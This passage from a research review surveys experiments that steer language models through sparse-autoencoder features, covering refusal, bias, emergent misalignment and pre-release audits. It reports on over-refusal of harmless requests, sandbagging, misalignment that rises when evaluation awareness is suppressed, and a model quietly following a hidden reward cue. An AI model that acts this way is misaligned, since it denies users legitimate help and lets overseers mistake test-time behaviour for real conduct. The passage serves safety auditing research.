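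To see whether refusal itself was the problem, O'Brien and colleagues clamped an unrelated feature that makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy. This could lower accuracy more than clamping the refusal feature did, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage seems to come from forcing any feature to a high value everywhere, whatever it stands for. The normalisation described above may contribute, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't test any explanation.

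Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed the same trade-off. Steering raised its refusal rate on Wild Guard's harmful requests from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered its MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure about a prompt, which would leave most ordinary requests unsteered.

### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a broader trial from the same period. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias and political views, at factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on a set of medical research questions stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the same range suited all 29 features.

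Feature labels only partly predicted the effects of steering. Moving a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and moving a feature for left-wing ideologies over the same range lowered it by 47%, as their labels suggested. But the abortion feature also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration itself raised them by only 3.9%.

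The label "gender bias awareness" was even less helpful, because it leaves unclear whether strengthening the feature should increase or reduce bias. Strengthening it raised the gender-bias score by 10% on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test for stereotypes. It also raised the age-bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age. The researchers concluded, as Arad and colleagues later did, that the texts that activate a feature don't reliably show what it does.

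The most promising result came from a feature for multiple perspectives and balance. At a factor of 5, it lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, while accuracy on the same questions stayed about the same. The researchers noticed this feature after testing all 29, so the result needs to be tested on new questions before anyone relies on it. All 29 features were related to bias or politics, so the researchers did not measure how much an unrelated feature would have changed these scores. The scores were also noisy because each was based on ten sampled answers per question.

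Side effects of this kind may not be unique to steering. In a preliminary comparison on abortion and immigration, Anthropic found that prompts had off-target effects comparable to those of feature edits.

In a later study, *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used part of BBQ to compute eight steering vectors, one for each type of bias. After tuning on BBQ, the vectors improved results there by an average of 12.8%. The gain on two other datasets was smaller, at 8.3% on CLEAR-Bias and only 1% on StereoSet. These vectors don't come from an SAE, but Anthropic's balance feature would also be worth testing on other datasets.

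### Refusal features compared with random ones

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment on two newer models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They again started from a single refusal of one harmful request. They chose the layer to edit using a difference-in-means vector between harmful and harmless prompts, tested the features active on at least five tokens of the refusal, and kept the most effective one. For comparison, they also steered with a random feature.

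The table gives refusal rates in percent. The mixed set combines ordinary instructions with harmful requests from several collections.

| Model and test | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, random feature | Harmful, refusal feature | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, refusal feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, Wild Guard | 26.3 | 0.9 | 40.1 | 4.3 | 18.3 |
| 1.7B, mixed set | 41.7 | 0.3 | 66.7 | 0.9 | 10.6 |
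| 4B, XSTest | 68.5 | 2.3 | 95.0 | 3.2 | 51.6 |
| 4B, mixed set | 76.0 | 1.2 | 93.0 | 0.8 | 28.5 |

The scoring rule counts a response as a refusal if it contains one of a dozen phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so gibberish counts as not refusing. The drop in refusals in the random-feature column therefore doesn't show that the model gave usable answers to harmful requests. He and colleagues take it as a sign that the random edit disrupted the model indiscriminately. Because the random edit lowered the refusal rate, the rise with the refusal feature wasn't a general result of disturbing the model.

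In the 4B model, the edit raised refusals of harmless requests more than refusals of harmful ones on every test. On Wild Guard, they rose by 26 and 14 percentage points respectively. In the smaller model, refusals of harmful requests rose more on two tests, and the two rates rose about equally on the third. He and colleagues wanted the model to refuse every request, so the extra refusals are a partial success by their own aim. But the feature seems to promote refusing without helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which matters to anyone who wants a safer assistant.

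The results are also close to a best case, because He and colleagues chose the steering strength from curves measured on the same three test sets. Refusals of harmful requests peaked at a moderate strength and fell almost to zero at higher ones. He and colleagues didn't measure how the edit affected knowledge or reasoning, where O'Brien and colleagues had found the most damage.

### Stray languages, repetition and refusal training in Qwen

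*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection of SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released in May 2026, examines less serious faults, such as a model slipping into Chinese while answering in English. In five models, the encoder's score for a Chinese-language feature rose over several tokens before the slip. Subtracting the feature's direction at the token just before the slip made the slip less likely, and larger subtractions worked better. Subtracting the direction of an irrelevant language had almost no effect.

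Few trials have an effect this easy to predict, partly because the edit was in the final layer. But the experimenters already knew where each slip would happen. That information wouldn't be available in deployment, so the system would have to edit every token or detect when the score was rising.

The Qwen team therefore used the features in training instead, fine-tuning models with an extra penalty whenever the Chinese features rose above their usual level on text in other languages. With 210,000 training examples, 0.22% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses slipped into Chinese, compared with 0.81% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.66% and 0.96%. The penalty had mixed effects on other abilities. In a version of the 8B model trained on less data, it lowered scores by 2.1 points on MMLU and 2.9 on a test of common sense, and raised the score on a coding test by 2.4.

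Strengthening certain features made Qwen3-8B repeat itself, and suppressing them reduced the repetition. The same features were active when the model repeated something for a good reason, such as restating a question on request. Training the model to keep them low could have damaged that ability, so endless repetition needed a different approach.

The researchers used steering to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their rewards. They steered one answer in each group toward repetition, so the model regularly practised avoiding a fault that otherwise rarely comes up. In all three models they tried, endless repetition fell much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Over the whole of this training, scores rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points on multilingual mathematics and fell by 0.7 to 2.1 on instruction-following.

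The researchers first tried to steer the model toward better answers, but gave up because steering didn't produce correct reasoning over several steps and could make the text less fluent. Poor fluency matters much less in an answer that the model is learning to avoid.

*Qwen-Scope* also uses features to create training data for refusal, without editing the features themselves. The researchers looked for safety-related features that their existing training data never activated, and had a language model write examples that did. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on two sets of 8,000 safety examples, one taken entirely from the existing data and the other half newly written. The combined safety score was 71.75 with the first set and 77.75 with the second. The whole gain came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, which fell from 34.5% to 20.5%. Harmful requests succeeded slightly more often, at 24%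 compared with 22%. Clamping a refusal feature had instead made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also many more harmless ones.

### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million features for the middle layer.

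They measured each feature's average value on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose averages rose most. They then steered with each one, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Of the ten features that stood out, the one with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", made the original model give misaligned answers when they strengthened it. Weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

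The second result is more convincing, because almost any damage to a model might produce some bad answers but is unlikely to make a malicious model behave well. The ten features also worked across several fine-tuned models, so they weren't a quirk of one training run. Their effect on new prompts is less well tested, because the researchers used the same 44 questions to select the features and measure their effects.

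Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning shortened the list of candidate features from 2.1 million to 1,000, but steering was needed to find which of those mattered. The toxic persona feature was more useful as a warning sign, since its activity sometimes showed that a training run was going wrong before the model's sampled answers did.

Fine-tuning is a simple alternative to editing features as a remedy for misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully removed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. The fine-tuned model needs no edit while it runs.

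In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel out. They then read the labels of the features that differed most and picked about 30 per model.

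Strengthening about a fifth of these features made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest feature led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% for the harmful fine-tuning itself. Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, taken from the same lists of features that had changed most. The average rate of misaligned answers was 0.2% or less for the random features and between 2.2% and 4.6% for those they had picked.

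Labels therefore helped more here than in Anthropic's harder test with groups of similar-looking features. But four fifths of the features Vetter and colleagues picked didn't have the effect they were looking for, and how much a feature had risen in fine-tuning didn't predict whether it would have that effect.

A feature's success at inducing misalignment did not predict its success at removing it. One Gemma 2 feature reduced misaligned answers to about 1% in models fine-tuned on medical, legal and security advice. But the features that induced misalignment most strongly in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not remove it consistently across the three fields. Strengthening features that the harmful fine-tuning had weakened worked about as well as weakening the harmful ones. All these rates come from eight questions, with 30 sampled answers to each, so they are weak evidence about behaviour in longer conversations.

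### Edits in audits before release

A developer tests a model before release to learn how it will behave in use. If the model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, which auditors call evaluation awareness, good behaviour in the tests may not carry over. Auditors can weaken the features or directions linked to evaluation awareness and check whether the model behaves differently. The edit is only needed during the audit, so some loss of quality is acceptable, as long as that loss alone doesn't cause the change in behaviour.

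Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, showed that linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes also classified existing safety tests as tests. Steering with evaluation-related SAE features partly uncovered sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test. An edit that brings out hidden ability is fairly strong evidence because, as with the repaired models above, a random disturbance would rarely raise a score.

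Most audits look for the opposite change, from good behaviour to bad, and their evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic used such edits to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that evaluation-related features had become more active over the later stages of training. It also reports that suppressing them, or steering with vectors from contrasting prompts, made the model mention less often that it was in a test and sometimes made misaligned responses more common. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives a misalignment rate of 0% without steering and 8% after subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector.

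A rise from 0% to 8% could mean that the model had behaved well because it was in a test, or that the edit disrupted whatever normally keeps its behaviour in check. The second explanation should not be ruled out, because He and colleagues' random feature nearly eliminated refusal phrases despite having no known connection to refusal. To tell the two explanations apart, auditors need the misalignment rate under random edits that disturb the model equally. A result of no change would also be hard to interpret, because later layers can counteract an edit.

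In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference in activations between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. They added this difference at every layer, at about a tenth of the typical length of the middle layer's vectors. They had also trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. To check whether the edit had changed the activations as intended, they counted how often the descriptions mentioned a test.

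On all six tests, steering toward evaluation awareness produced more such descriptions and steering away from it produced fewer, even on knowledge tests where the model never mentioned being tested. Part of this agreement may be automatic, because the edit also changes the layer that the descriptions are about. Suppressing awareness also made the model's own remarks about being tested rarer in three of the nine alignment tests from the audit, which is stronger evidence. In the other six, both measures were near zero before steering, so they had almost no room to fall.

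Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a random vector as a control. They told Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of the model's activation at one token of the system prompt and changed "reward" to "penalty". They turned both descriptions back into activations and added the difference at that token.

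The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did before the edit or with a random vector, and it still answered with a number every time. The researchers had predicted this effect before making the edit. The edited description changed only what was rewarded and did not name a number to write. However, the test used a single toy prompt, on which the model's behaviour was brittle even without steering.

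Anthropic also used these methods on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, suppressing directions linked to evaluation awareness increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse. This agrees with the Sonnet 4.5 result, but the same question about random edits applies.

The Mythos audit also steered the model with emotion vectors. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card's methods, reports that steering toward positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering toward negative ones reduced them. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the published results fit two hypotheses. The vectors could represent emotions that influence behaviour, or they could represent the situation the model is in. The system card uses both emotion vectors and SAE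 features, but it doesn't report them together for the episodes that matter most for alignment. Doing so could help show which hypothesis is right, and therefore what an edit to an "emotion" changes.
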